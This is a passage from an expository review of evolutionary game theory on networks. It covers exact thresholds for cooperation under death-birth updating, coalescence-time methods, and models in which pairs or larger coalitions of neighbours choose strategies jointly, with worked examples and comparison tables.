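| 4 | 16 | 4.26 | 4 |
| 5 | no ratio is enough | 5.44 | 5 |
| 9 | no ratio is enough | 10.76 | 9 |

Taylor and colleagues tested the formula by simulating networks of 6 to 20 players with three neighbours each, with 10,000 trials for each combination of size and benefit, and it predicted the outcomes well. The formula also explains why b/c > k had seemed necessary but not sufficient in simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues. With 100 players and ten neighbours each, the threshold given by the formula is 12.25, not 10. The threshold for imitation in a finite population is (N(k + 2) − 2k − 2)/(N − 2k − 2), which is 6.56 for 100 players with four neighbours each.

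The denominator of the death-birth formula reaches zero when k is half of N. This happens, for example, when the players are divided into two equal teams and each player is linked to everyone on the other team and nobody on its own. When a player dies, all the candidates for its place are on the other team and have the same neighbours. They therefore receive the same amount of help, but the cooperators among them have lower payoffs because giving help reduces their own. This gives defectors the advantage however large b is.

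With even more links, a larger benefit hurts cooperators. On a complete graph, a defector has one more cooperating neighbour than a cooperator does, because a cooperator can't be its own neighbour, and each increase in b widens the defector's lead. The formula then gives a negative number. For ten players who are all linked, it gives −9, which means that selection favours spite (paying a cost to harm others) if the harm to each neighbour is more than nine times the cost. The condition k < N/2 is a serious restriction on small groups, where everyone often deals with nearly everyone else.

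The formula does not include clustering, so a lattice and a random regular network of the same size and degree have the same threshold. This is not the case when players imitate the best neighbour. Under weak selection, no solid block of cooperators lasts long enough to matter, and the threshold depends only on how often a player's strategy and its neighbour's come from a recent common source.

The starting arrangement can still matter in a small population. The formula holds for one cooperator, or for any number placed at random. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, extended it to any arrangement. On the Petersen graph, a symmetric network of ten players with three neighbours each, one cooperator needs a ratio above 6. By their formula, two cooperators who are neighbours need only 5.5, but two who are not neighbours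 need 6.3. Above these ratios, selection raises the pair's chance of taking over above 2/10, the chance they would have if payoffs had no influence. On some networks, adding cooperators in the wrong places makes the threshold infinite. Chen and colleagues also found that no starting arrangement makes selection favour cooperation under birth-death updating. In large populations, all these thresholds converge to k.

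### Networks of any shape

In most real networks, the number of neighbours varies from player to player, and some links matter more than others. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* gives the exact threshold for death-birth updating on any network with any link weights, again under weak selection. A link's weight determines both how often two players interact and how likely one is to take over the other's place. A player's payoff is the average over its interactions, not the total.

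The method traces strategies backwards. Under death-birth updating, each player's strategy came from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Without selection, this line of descent is a random walk on the network, and two players' lines eventually meet at a common ancestor. To model this, one walk starts at each player, and a coin toss at every step decides which walk moves to a random neighbour. The expected number of steps until the walks meet is the pair's coalescence time. It is also the expected time the two players spend with different strategies when one mutant appears at random and its descendants spread or die out by chance, so pairs with short coalescence times usually have the same strategy.

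Now let t₁ be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a one-step walk, t₂ the average for a two-step walk and t₃ for a three-step walk. (The walks start at a random player, with better-connected players proportionally more likely.) A cooperator's neighbours are one step away, its competitors under death-birth updating are two steps away, and the competitors' neighbours are three steps away. The cooperator's competitors sometimes cooperate and pay the cost too, so its extra cost is proportional to ct₂. Its extra benefit is proportional to b(t₃ − t₁), because what counts is how much more it resembles its own neighbours than its competitors' neighbours. Cooperation is therefore favoured, if t₃ is greater than t₁, when b/c exceeds

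t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

On a regular network, t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3, which recovers the finite-population formula.

A path of four players, 1–2–3–4, is small enough to work by hand. Start with players 1 and 2. Half the time the walk from 1 moves first, and it can only go to 2, where they meet. Otherwise the walk from 2 moves, and it is equally likely to go to 1, where they meet, or to 3. Writing τ₁₂ for the coalescence time of players 1 and 2, this means

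τ₁₂ = 1 + τ₁₃/4.

The same reasoning for the other pairs gives

τ₂₃ = 1 + τ₁₃/2,
τ₁₄ = 1 + τ₁₃,
τ₁₃ = 1 + τ₂₃/2 + τ₁₂/4 + τ₁₄/4.

The solution is τ₁₂ = 15/7, τ₂₃ = 23/7, τ₁₃ = 32/7 and τ₁₄ = 39/7, and by symmetry players 3 and 4 have the same time as 1 and 2. A one-step walk is equally likely to follow any of the three links, so t₁ = (15 + 23 + 15)/21 = 53/21. Two-step walks end where they began two times in three, and otherwise two places away, so t₂ = 32/21. Three-step walks end one place away or at the far end of the path, and averaging over them gives t₃ = 61/21. The threshold is

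(32/21)/(61/21 − 53/21) = 4.

That is well above the average number of neighbours, which is 1.5. Still, of the six ways to connect four players with equal links, the path is the only one in which selection can favour cooperation. In the other five it cannot, however high the ratio. One of these is the ring made by joining the two ends of the path, where cooperation fails because the two candidates for any empty place have the same two neighbours.

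For larger networks a computer has to solve the equations. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* reports thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Selection could favour cooperation on 71 percent of them, and in each of those the threshold was above the network's average number of neighbours. So in that sample b/c > k was necessary but often not sufficient. The threshold can be lower than the average number of neighbours on other networks. If many star-shaped networks have their hubs linked together, the threshold approaches 3/2, while the average number of neighbours is 2.

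Strong ties between pairs of players help cooperation most. Suppose ten players all interact with one another. If all links have equal weight, no ratio is high enough to favour cooperation. But if the players are paired off and each pair's link has 20 times the weight of the others, about 70 percent of a player's interactions are with its partner, and the threshold becomes 2.5. Each player still has nine neighbours but behaves almost as if it had two. Allen and Nowak measure this with what they call the Simpson degree, which is one divided by the chance that two random draws from a player's interactions pick the same neighbour. In this example it is 1.9. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) uses a related "effective degree" for all networks in which every player's links have the same total weight.

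### Limits of the theory

In their October 2026 review, Wang and colleagues describe this work as a complement to simulation and set out why it can't replace it.

Its most basic assumption is weak selection. The simulations in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* matched the theory well when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 percent, so the results hold a little beyond the limit in which they are exact. No efficient general method can exist for selection of arbitrary strength unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Wang and colleagues note that exact calculations with such selection are feasible only on special networks such as stars. There is a version of pair approximation for strong selection, but it is not exact and gives no concise formulas.

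Even when selection is weak, the computation required limits how large a population can be analysed. The equations for coalescence times involve every pair of players, so for N players their matrix has N² rows and N² columns. According to Wang and colleagues, a personal laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 players, and the largest population in the literature has about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000. The limit doesn't matter for a handful of players, as in the path of four.

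Fixation is a questionable measure for some purposes. Cooperators and defectors can coexist for a long time under stronger selection, and the theory predicts little about their shares when they do. Researchers also disagree about how much a threshold can tell us about a network. Peña and colleagues claimed in 2016 that one could use such thresholds to rank population structures unambiguously by their potential to promote cooperation. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* disputes this.

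Finally, the exact results depend on simple models. Pair approximation ignores triangles, which makes no difference to the donation game's threshold on a regular network but gives the wrong answer for public goods games, in which a whole group shares each player's contribution. Coalescence times can handle those games, but more complicated payoffs may require meeting times for three or more players at once. A new way of revising strategies is harder still to analyse, and Wang and colleagues say that one must then derive everything from the beginning. Coalitions of best-responding players depart even further from these models, because they can adopt a strategy that none of their neighbours uses. That leaves no line of descent to trace back, so their thresholds have to come from comparing the payoffs of joint moves directly.

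## Two neighbours who decide together

The payoffs of joint moves are easy to compare when a coalition has only two members. Das Bairagya and colleagues built their 2026 model around this case. Their players sit on a ring, and each plays the donation game with its two neighbours.

At each step the model picks one player at random. With probability p, that player teams up with one of its two neighbours, also chosen at random, and the pair makes a coalitional better response. Otherwise the player revises alone and makes a best response, which is always to defect. The pair dissolves after its decision, and either member may later revise alone or with its other neighbour.

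### What a pair will agree to

Take two neighbouring defectors, Alice and Bob, on any network where everyone has k neighbours. Suppose i of Alice's other neighbours cooperate, so she earns ib. If she and Bob both switch to cooperation, she also receives b from Bob, and she pays c for each of her k neighbours. She now earns (i + 1)b − kc, so her gain is

b − kc.

The number i has dropped out because the help from her other neighbours doesn't depend on what she does, and the same is true for Bob. Two neighbouring defectors therefore agree to cooperate when b/c is above k, even if everyone around them defects. On the ring, k is 2, so the threshold is b = 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating raises each player's payoff from 0 to 1 if the pair is surrounded by defectors, and from 3 to 4 if it has a cooperator on either side.

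Das Bairagya and colleagues state the general condition as b ≥ kc. But when b equals kc, two partners with k neighbours each would both break even by cooperating. A better response requires at least one member to gain, so the pair stays as it is. If one partner has more neighbours than the other, its total cost of cooperating is higher, so its degree sets the threshold for both.

For two cooperators the sign is reversed. Each gains kc − b if they defect together, so they do this when b/c is below k and keep cooperating when it is above. A pair never agrees to a move in which only one member switches, because switching alone to cooperation lowers the switcher's payoff by kc, and switching alone to defection lowers the partner's by b.

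That leaves pairs with one cooperator and one defector, and these never change. Suppose Alice defects, Bob cooperates and Alice's other neighbour defects, on a ring with b = 3 and c = 1. Alice earns 3. She would earn 1 if she and Bob both cooperated, 0 if both defected and −2 if they swapped strategies, so she vetoes all three changes. In an earlier simulation study of joint decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks*, Angus and Newton (2020) also observe that any alternative would leave the defector in such a pair worse off.

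| Who revises | Before | After | Condition on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | two defectors | two cooperators | b > 2c |
| Pair | two cooperators | two defectors | b < 2c |
| Pair | one of each | no change | any b |
| Single player | cooperator | defector | any b |
| Single player | defector | no change | any b |

A defector with cooperators on both sides won't agree to cooperate with either neighbour, because it profits from both and has nothing to gain from an agreement. It can return to cooperation only if one of those neighbours, revising alone, defects first. The two then form a pair of defectors, who can agree to cooperate if b is above 2c.

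### When cooperation survives

The simulations cover 100 values of p from 0 to 1 and 100 values of b from c to 4c. Each run lasts 10,000 steps, during which a player starts about 100 decisions.

If b is at most 2c and p is below 1, all players end up defecting. Pairs either agree to defect or do nothing, and any remaining cooperators switch to defection when they revise alone. All players also end up defecting when p = 0, however large b is.

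If b is above 2c and p is between 0 and 1, cooperators and defectors both persist indefinitely. Neither can take over permanently, because if everyone defects, the first two neighbours to decide together will cooperate, and if everyone cooperates, the first player to decide alone will defect. The share of cooperators fluctuates around an average that doesn't depend on how many there were at the start.

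Das Bairagya and colleagues call the changes between these outcomes phase transitions, a physics term for a qualitative change in a system's behaviour at a critical value. If p is fixed, raising b past 2c makes the long-run share of cooperators jump from zero to a positive value, and the jump is larger when p is higher. If b is above 2c, raising p from zero makes the share grow gradually.

### How many players cooperate

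The balance between joint and single decisions determines the share of cooperators, x. Let d be the fraction of links on the ring that join two defectors. A joint decision is equally likely to fall on any link, and if it falls on one between two defectors, the population gains two cooperators. A single decision loses one cooperator whenever it falls on a cooperator. If one unit of time contains N decisions, then for b above 2c

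dx/dt = 2pd − (1 − p)x.

This leaves d to be found. It depends on how the strategies are arranged, and the equation for d involves groups of four players in a row. Das Bairagya and colleagues close the calculation with pair approximation. The long-run share of cooperators is then

x = (7p + 2 − √(4 + 12p − 15p²))/(8p + 2).

At p = 0.5 the square root is 2.5, so x = (5.5 − 2.5)/6 = 0.5. At p = 0.1, x is (2.7 − 2.247)/2.8, or about 0.16, and at p = 0.9 it is (8.3 − 1.628)/9.2, or about 0.73.

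For very small p, the share of players who cooperate is roughly 2p. If one decision in a hundred is joint, about 2 percent of players cooperate. Any amount of joint decision-making, however small, sustains some cooperation. The share approaches 80 percent as p approaches 1.

Neither b nor c appears in the formula, so once b exceeds 2c, increasing it further does not change how many players cooperate. At p = 0.5, half of them cooperate whether b is 2.1 times c or 100 times c. This is because the members of a pair agree to any move that benefits them both, however slightly, and a player deciding alone defects however much its neighbours lose. More cooperation in this model would require more frequent joint decisions.

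The formula fits the simulations well. For b = 3 and c = 1, Das Bairagya and colleagues compared its predictions with simulations at 20 values of p, and every prediction was within one standard deviation of the simulated average. The cruder assumption that neighbours' strategies are independent fails when p is high. Setting d to (1 − x)² in the equation above gives 79 percent cooperators at p = 0.9 and a complete takeover by cooperators as p approaches 1. These estimates are too high because stranded defectors are seldom next to another defector, so they rarely get the chance to switch.

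### Cooperators who earn less

The same solution gives the share of mixed links, from which one can work out who is next to whom and what they earn. The payoffs in the table are for b = 3 and c = 1.

| p | Share of cooperators | Cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours | Cooperators among a defector's neighbours | Cooperator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
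| 0.1 | 16% | 32% | 13% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% | 85% | 2.1 | 5.1 |

Das Bairagya and colleagues write that cooperation in their model ultimately benefits from the clustering of cooperators, as it does under network reciprocity, and that joint decisions create the clusters. Their equations support this only when fewer than half of all decisions are joint. When exactly half are joint (p = 0.5), cooperators are next to each other as often as they would be by chance. Above that, cooperators have fewer cooperating neighbours than defectors have, because most of the remaining defectors sit between two cooperators.

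Two neighbours who switch to cooperation together form a small cluster, and each agrees only because the other's simultaneous switch makes its own profitable. Angus and Newton call this an instantaneous form of direct reciprocity (helping someone because they help you in return). But cooperation can persist even if the cluster doesn't last. At p = 0.9, the average defector earns about two and a half times as much as the average cooperator, yet nearly three quarters of the players cooperate. This is possible because each player in the model compares its payoff only with what it could get itself, alone or with a partner, and not with what others earn.

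### When nobody ever decides alone

The case p = 1 is different because players never get the chance to defect on their own. If b is above 2c, the number of cooperators can't fall. Pairs of defectors keep switching to cooperation until no two defectors are adjacent, and then nothing can change. On a ring of 100 players, the final number of cooperators can be anything from 50 to 100, depending on the starting arrangement and which pairs form first.

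The model's equations have an exact solution for this case. If half the players cooperate at the start, in random positions, the final share of cooperators on a large ring is 1 − 1/(2e), or about 82 percent. If everyone defects at the start, it is 1 − 1/e², or about 86 percent. Starting with no cooperators leads to more cooperation because cooperators scattered at random leave more defectors isolated between them.

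Below the threshold, pairs of cooperators agree to defect until no two cooperators are adjacent. If half the players, chosen at random, cooperate at the start, about 18 percent of all players still cooperate at the end. Each of them would gain by defecting, but they can only change together with a neighbour, and their neighbours, who are all defectors, veto every joint change. If b is exactly 2c, the starting arrangement never changes.

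When neighbours always decide together (p = 1), cooperators can survive whatever the benefit, so this case is a poor guide to what joint decisions achieve. If neighbours have even a small chance of deciding alone, the stuck cooperators eventually disappear when the benefit is below the threshold.

### The same ratio as death-birth updating

A pair of best-responding players cooperates only if b/c exceeds k. Weak selection favours cooperation under the same condition in a large population with death-birth updating. Das Bairagya and colleagues note this resemblance and also compare their condition to Hamilton's rule, with the network taking the place of relatedness.

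Both derivations end in b − kc, for related reasons. In each, a cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour, which adds b to its payoff, and helps k times, which subtracts kc. Under death-birth updating, the cooperator is compared with a rival for an empty place, and it has the additional neighbour only on average, because of shared descent. In a pair, the additional neighbour is the partner, and the player's payoff is compared with what it earned just before. This second calculation needs no averaging, so it holds exactly in a population of any size.

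Death-birth thresholds are higher in small populations. *Evolutionary games on cycles* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) derives them exactly for the ring, where the offspring of one cooperator always form a single unbroken block. The result agrees with the finite-population formula from the previous section. The table compares the thresholds from that formula with those for pairs.

| Network | Death-birth: selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds | Pairs: cooperation survives if b/c exceeds |
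|---|---|---|
| Ring of 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ring of 100 | 2.04 | 2 |
| 10 players, 4 neighbours each | 16 | 4 |
| 100 players, 4 neighbours each | 4.26 | 4 |
| 10 players, all linked | no ratio is enough | 9 |

The two columns are nearly the same in large, sparse populations. They differ widely in small groups where most players are linked, and in the last row the pairs can sustain cooperation where death-birth updating cannot.

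However, the columns measure different things. The death-birth figure concerns a lone cooperator's chance of taking over, which can remain small even above the threshold. The pair figure is the ratio above which some players are always likely to be cooperating, provided that some but not all decisions are joint. A population above the death-birth threshold can become fully cooperative and stay that way, while one above the pair threshold recovers from universal defection but cannot stay fully cooperative.

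The death-birth figures assume weak selection, although cooperators' advantage doesn't always depend on it. Ohtsuki and Nowak give a prisoner's dilemma with T = 11, R = 10, P = 2 and S = 1 in which selection favours cooperators on a large ring whether it is weak or strong. (These payoffs are a donation game with b = 9 and c = 1, plus 2 points for everyone.) Pairs respond to any gain, so their threshold doesn't depend on the strength of selection.

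Whether joint decisions lower the critical ratio therefore depends on the baseline. With joint decisions the critical ratio is k, the same as under death-birth updating in a large population. When players best-respond alone, no ratio is high enough for cooperation, so joint decisions lower the threshold to k. The second comparison is fairer because it changes only who decides.

### What the model assumes about partners

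Das Bairagya and colleagues identify a key limitation in their assumption that collaboration costs nothing. They expect that a cost, whether it falls on all members or only on the one who proposes the coalition, would shrink the range in which cooperation survives and could eliminate that range. With b = 3 and c = 1 on a ring, each defector in a pair gains 1 when both switch to cooperation. If meeting and agreeing took more than 1 from either member's payoff, that member would refuse. Near the threshold the gain is close to zero, so even a tiny cost would prevent agreement.

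The model also assumes that partners communicate honestly and carry out what they agreed. Suppose Alice and Bob, with defectors on either side, agree to cooperate at b = 3 and c = 1. If both do so, each earns 1. If Alice defects, she earns 3 and Bob earns −2. Keeping the agreement is thus itself a prisoner's dilemma, which the model avoids by assuming that members are bound by their joint choice. Das Bairagya and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and impossible to verify, could allow deception. They suggest that costly signals that deceivers would find hard to imitate might keep partners honest, but they leave that for future work.

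Because the commitment lasts only for the decision itself, cooperation depends on a steady supply of new agreements. Angus and Newton tested this in their own version, which has 32 players on random networks, by switching off joint decisions for 1,000 periods. Cooperation quickly fell to zero, then returned to its earlier level soon after joint decisions resumed. On the ring, with b above 2c, the equation for dx/dt predicts the same collapse. Once p drops to zero, about 5 percent of the cooperators remain after an average of three turns per player.

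### Pairs of imitators

All of this concerns players who work out what is best for them. In most of the models in the two previous sections, players instead copy successful others or are replaced by successful neighbours. No published model appears to let coalitions revise their strategies in those ways. Das Bairagya and colleagues left such rules out because of the difficulties mentioned in the first section and to isolate the immediate benefits of acting together.

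The nearest result for death-birth updating is the slightly lower threshold that Chen and colleagues found for two cooperators who start out as neighbours. On a ring of ten players, their formula gives a threshold of 2.5 for such a pair and 2.67 for a single cooperator. But after the start, each player lives, dies and reproduces separately, and the two never decide anything together.

The closest later work on imitation is *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026). Its players belong to several overlapping groups, and in each group contributions to a common pool are multiplied and shared equally. Under one rule, a player picks a group at random and tends to copy its more successful members. Under another, the player favours successful groups and then copies any member at random. In networks built from records of political collaboration, selection on average favoured cooperation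 under the first rule only once each unit contributed returned about 1.2 units to the contributor, who therefore gained by contributing anyway. Under the second rule, a return of about 0.1 was enough. Favouring successful groups can evidently help cooperators a great deal, but here too each player revises its strategy alone.

The pair threshold may not carry over to imitators. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (2026) studies a snowdrift game with a third option that has a fixed payoff whatever the neighbours do. Its results support earlier findings that best response and imitation can have opposite effects on cooperation. Best response promoted cooperation through checkerboard-like patterns, whereas cooperators in imitation models tend to form compact clusters.

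Imitation might help or hurt cooperation on the ring, as a small example shows. Suppose pairs still agree on joint moves, but a player revising alone copies its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour is doing better. Let b = 3 and c = 1. Two cooperators surrounded by defectors earn 1 each, and the defectors beside them earn 3, so a cooperator who gets a turn alone will defect, just as under best response. In a block of three, the middle cooperator earns 4, so the two at the ends copy it and continue to cooperate. Under best response, any of the three would defect at its first turn alone. Imitation would therefore protect clusters that joint decisions had built. But a defector between two cooperators earns 6, the highest possible payoff, and both neighbours would copy it. Under best response, its payoff would not affect their choices.

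Stranded defectors are common when most decisions are joint, so the second effect could be large. If cooperation died out, imitators would also need pairs to reintroduce it. Which effect is larger at a given ratio of b to c is an open question.

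## Larger coalitions and denser networks

When two neighbouring defectors agree to cooperate, each gains only one new cooperating neighbour. In a larger coalition a member can gain several, so it may cover the cost of cooperating at a lower ratio of b to c. How much lower depends on how the members are linked, because a coalition only has to be connected, so some members may not be neighbours.

### The share of neighbours inside the coalition

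Suppose a group of defectors considers switching to cooperation together. Take a member with l neighbours, h of whom belong to the group. By switching it pays c for each of its l neighbours and receives b from each of the h, while the help it gets from outsiders stays the same. Its gain is

hb − lc,

so it will go along if

h/l ≥ c/b.

Each member must have at least a fraction c/b of its neighbours inside the group. Das Bairagya and colleagues derive this condition in an appendix to their 2026 paper. At b/c = 3, every member needs at least a third of its neighbours in the group, and at least one member needs more than a third so that somebody gains. The pair is the case h = 1.

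Only neighbours who switch to cooperation count towards h. A coalition may include players who already cooperate, but a defector receives their help whatever it decides, so their presence gives it no reason to switch. The last defector in an otherwise cooperative coalition therefore always refuses to switch.

Das Bairagya and colleagues derive a threshold from the condition that is sufficient but sometimes higher than necessary. They divide the largest number of neighbours any member has by the smallest number any member has inside the group. Suppose a hub with six neighbours forms a group with three of them, who have two neighbours each and no links to one another. The hub has three of its six neighbours inside the group and the others each have one of two, so all four gain once b/c exceeds 2, but the published formula gives a threshold of 6. The two thresholds are equal when everyone has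 the same number of neighbours.

Economists had used the same measure for a different problem. Morris (1997), in *Contagion*, calls a group p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are also in the group. His players want to match their neighbours' choices, so a cohesive group that follows an old convention keeps following it. In a prisoner's dilemma, cohesion helps a group reach an agreement but does nothing to make members keep it, since each still gains by defecting alone. Newton and Sercombe (2020), in *Agency, potential and contagion*, related joint decisions to Morris's measure in a study of how innovations spread.

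### Blocks on a lattice

Das Bairagya and colleagues don't apply their condition to the square lattice, but the calculation is short. Each player there has four neighbours, so a coalition of two needs b/c to be above 4. A coalition of three needs the same ratio, because the players at the two ends of a line or an L have only one neighbour in the coalition. In a two-by-two block, each player has two neighbours in the coalition, so b/c only needs to be above 2.

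On the four-neighbour lattice, no block larger than two-by-two lowers the threshold below 2. In any finite block, the player at the left end of the top row has no other members above it or to its left, so at most two of its four neighbours are inside the block. On the eight-neighbour lattice, the same player has at most four of its eight neighbours inside, so the limit is again 2. A pair on that lattice needs a ratio of 8, and a two-by-two block needs 8/3. The smallest block that reaches 2 there has twelve players, arranged as a four-by-four square without its corners, compared with four players on the four-neighbour lattice.

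Morris points out that when a coalition fills two adjacent rows of an infinite square lattice, each member has three of its four neighbours in the coalition. Such a coalition would need a ratio of only 4/3. On a 100 by 100 lattice with opposite edges joined, the two rows form a closed band of 200 players, so the limit of 2 holds only for blocks that do not wrap around the lattice.

The threshold is harder to lower on a ring. A coalition member at the end of a row has only one of its two neighbours in the coalition, so the threshold stays at 2 until the row covers the whole ring. Larger coalitions would not have lowered the threshold in the previous section.

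The table applies the condition to four large networks in which everyone has four neighbours. Each entry is the value of b/c above which some coalition of at most the given size can agree to cooperate when everyone defects. In the last network, one of Morris's examples, players belong to families of four, and each is linked to the other three members and to one outsider.

| Network | Pairs only | Up to three players | Up to four players |
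|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular network without short loops | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Kagome lattice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Families of four | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |

Under death-birth updating with weak selection, clustering has no effect on the threshold, so it is 4 for all of these networks. Clustering makes no difference to pairs either, but coalitions of three or more benefit from triangles and other short loops, which let several members be neighbours of one another without having many neighbours outside the coalition.

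### Coalitions inside coalitions

A block that can agree to cooperate may still contain smaller groups that prefer to defect. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a two-by-two block of cooperators on the square lattice is surrounded by defectors. Each of the four cooperators earns 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2. The table shows what happens when some of them switch to defecting.

| Who revises | Gain from defecting together | Decision |
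|---|---|---|
| One player | 4 | defects |
| Two neighbours | 1 each | both defect |
| Three players | 1 for the two at the ends, −2 for the one between them | keep cooperating |
| All four | −2 each | keep cooperating |

When two neighbours defect, each loses the other's help, worth 3, and saves 4. The two players left behind fall from 2 to −1, but they can't stop the pair. So at ratios between 2 and 4, coalitions of four form cooperating blocks, which pairs and single players break up by defecting. Above 4, pairs start cooperating too. If coalitions of up to four can form, the long-run share of cooperators should therefore jump at 2 and again at 4, whereas on the ring it jumps only once.

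Angus and Newton describe a general pattern in which the links that hold a large coalition together also connect each smaller coalition within it to players outside that smaller coalition. A closely linked group is therefore well placed to agree to cooperate, but the same links may make it hard for its subgroups to keep to the agreement.

Small groups nested within larger ones can undermine cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but when players only want to match their neighbours, such groups can help them abandon an inferior convention. *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution* (Newton and Angus, 2013) studies these matching games. If players revise their choices alone, an insular group can keep an inferior convention after everyone else has dropped it. If players can decide jointly, the group can keep it only if it contains no smaller group insular enough to profit from switching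 together.

### Random networks of 32 players

Angus and Newton simulated larger coalitions on irregular networks. When players revised their strategies alone, nobody cooperated on any of their networks. Other work also suggests that the choice of network matters little in this case. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated best response in a range of social dilemmas and found that the network had little effect on the outcome, except in coordination games on lattices.

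Angus and Newton's model places 32 players on a random network. The network's density is the fraction of possible links that exist, so a player has about three neighbours on average at a density of 0.10 and about nine at 0.30. Cooperation costs c and gives b to both the cooperator and the neighbour, where b < c < 2b. The cooperator's net cost is therefore c − b. The benchmark of b = 3 and c = 4 is thus a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.

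At each step, a randomly chosen connected group of one to five players revises its strategies. The number of members beyond the first is the number of successes in four tries, each with probability p, so groups tend to be larger when p is higher. This p is different from the one in the ring model. At p = 0.1, about a third of decisions involve more than one player, and at p = 0.5, only one in sixteen falls to a single player. Angus and Newton conclude that "relatively rare opportunities to collaborate" can support a good deal of cooperation, but joint decisions at low p are more common than they may seem.

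A group can switch to all cooperating or all defecting, provided that no member ends up worse off. If both options are allowed, a coin toss decides. A group of defectors can always continue defecting, so even when all its members would gain by cooperating, they do so only half the time. Members also agree to a move that leaves them no better off, which matters at the benchmark, where two adjacent players who each have three neighbours break exactly even by cooperating.

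Angus and Newton's rule also requires every member of a coalition to join in. In the model of Das Bairagya and colleagues, a coalition of five on a square lattice could let four players in a block cooperate while the fifth kept defecting. Under Angus and Newton's rule, the fifth would refuse to join at a benefit-to-cost ratio below 4, because it has only one neighbour in the group. Every possible group of five on that lattice has such a member.

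On sparse networks with frequent joint decisions, more than 70 percent of players cooperated under some of the payoffs that Angus and Newton tried. Each figure is an average over 50 random networks. Cooperation fell as density rose. In three example networks with benchmark payoffs and p = 0.5, only three players in the densest network cooperated to any real extent, and they did so between 10 and 30 percent of the time. The overall pattern also held on small-world networks, in populations of other sizes, from starts with full or zero cooperation, and when all members of a coalition had to be neighbours of one another.

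The share of cooperators could swing widely within a single run, especially at intermediate values of p. Angus and Newton attribute the swings to large groups that build up cooperation and small ones that undo it. New cooperation arose in predictable places, where closely linked players could form a coalition. Such coalitions also revived cooperation after the 1,000 steps without joint decisions described in the previous section.

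They also ran simulations with the payoffs of the general example from the first section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). With these payoffs, whether a defector gains by joining a group that switches to cooperation depends on what its neighbours outside the group do. It gains 2 for each neighbour who switches too, but loses 1 for each outside neighbour who defects and 2 for each who cooperates. To break even, it needs a third of its neighbours in the group if the outsiders all defect, and half if they all cooperate. Agreements therefore become harder to reach as cooperation spreads, unlike in the donation game.

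### Why density hurts

At the benchmark ratio of 3, a player with three neighbours needs one of them in the coalition, and a player with nine needs three. A player with twelve needs four, which is every other member of a coalition of five, so a player with thirteen or more can never agree to cooperate in such a coalition. Among 32 players, the average number of neighbours passes twelve at a density of about 0.39. Cooperation becomes difficult well below that density, because a random group of five seldom has enough links for every member to have three or four neighbours in the group.

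Das Bairagya and colleagues use the payoffs to explain the effect of density. In Angus and Newton's notation, two linked players with at most l neighbours each will agree to cooperate once b reaches cl/(l + 1). Since b must also stay below c, the range of suitable values is only c/(l + 1) wide. With c = 4, b has to be between 3 and 4 if l is 3, and between 3.6 and 4 if l is 9. They add that in the donation game, where b has no upper limit, cooperation can emerge on a network of any density if the ratio is high enough.

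That qualification matters because the shrinking range partly reflects the units used. Values of b from 3.6 up to 4 cover every benefit-to-cost ratio from 9 to infinity. Adding links raises the ratio that cooperation requires. Cooperation disappeared from Angus and Newton's dense networks because each set of simulations kept the actual ratio fixed as density rose. The explanation also relies on the threshold for pairs, although the simulations allowed coalitions of five. Five players who are all linked to one another and have nine neighbours each need a ratio of only 9/4.

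Angus and Newton say that the benefit of joint decisions declines with density "for fixed coalition size". The role of coalition size is clearest in a complete graph, where all N players are neighbours. Each member of a coalition of m players has m − 1 of its N − 1 neighbours in the coalition, and the threshold is (N − 1)/(m − 1).

| Coalition size among 32 players who are all linked | Defectors agree to cooperate if b/c exceeds |
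|---|---|
| 2 | 31 |
| 5 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 2.82 |
| 16 | 2.07 |
| 32 | 1 |

Denser networks make agreement harder in these simulations because coalitions have at most five members in a population of 32. If all 32 players could decide together, every player's neighbours would be in the coalition, and any benefit above the cost would be enough for them to cooperate on any network. Density alone is a poor guide to how hard agreement will be, because the number of neighbours also depends on the size of the population. A density of 0.10 means about three neighbours in a population of 32 but about 100 in a population of 1,000, where a coalition of five would achieve very little.

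In coordination games, dense networks can even be the safer setting for joint decisions. Newton and Angus found that coalitions speed up the move to the better of two conventions when everyone interacts with everyone, but can greatly slow it on more complex networks. For example, suppose two neighbours, with three neighbours each, have adopted the better convention while everyone around them keeps the old one. Matching a neighbour is worth 2.5 under the better convention and 1 under the old. Each of the two earns 2.5 and would get only 2 by going back alone, so neither would switch alone. If they go back together, each earns 3, so as a coalition they would abandon the better convention.

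In a prisoner's dilemma, the remaining defectors don't follow once most players cooperate, as they would in a coordination game that had tipped towards the better convention. On a complete graph, where every player is linked to every other, this limits even a coalition of everyone. If there are 32 players, with b = 3 and c = 1, and eleven of them have gone back to defecting, each of the eleven would lose 31 by returning to cooperation together and gain only 30 from the other ten, so they would refuse. No joint decision can bring them back until at least one more player defects.

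## Coalitions that pool payoffs or follow a leader

In the coalitions described so far, every member had a veto, so no joint decision could leave anyone worse off. Other researchers give coalitions more power over their members. Some let two partners add up their payoffs and accept a loss for one if the other gains more. Others add a leader who taxes the members and tells them how to treat outsiders.

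### Pairs that add up their payoffs

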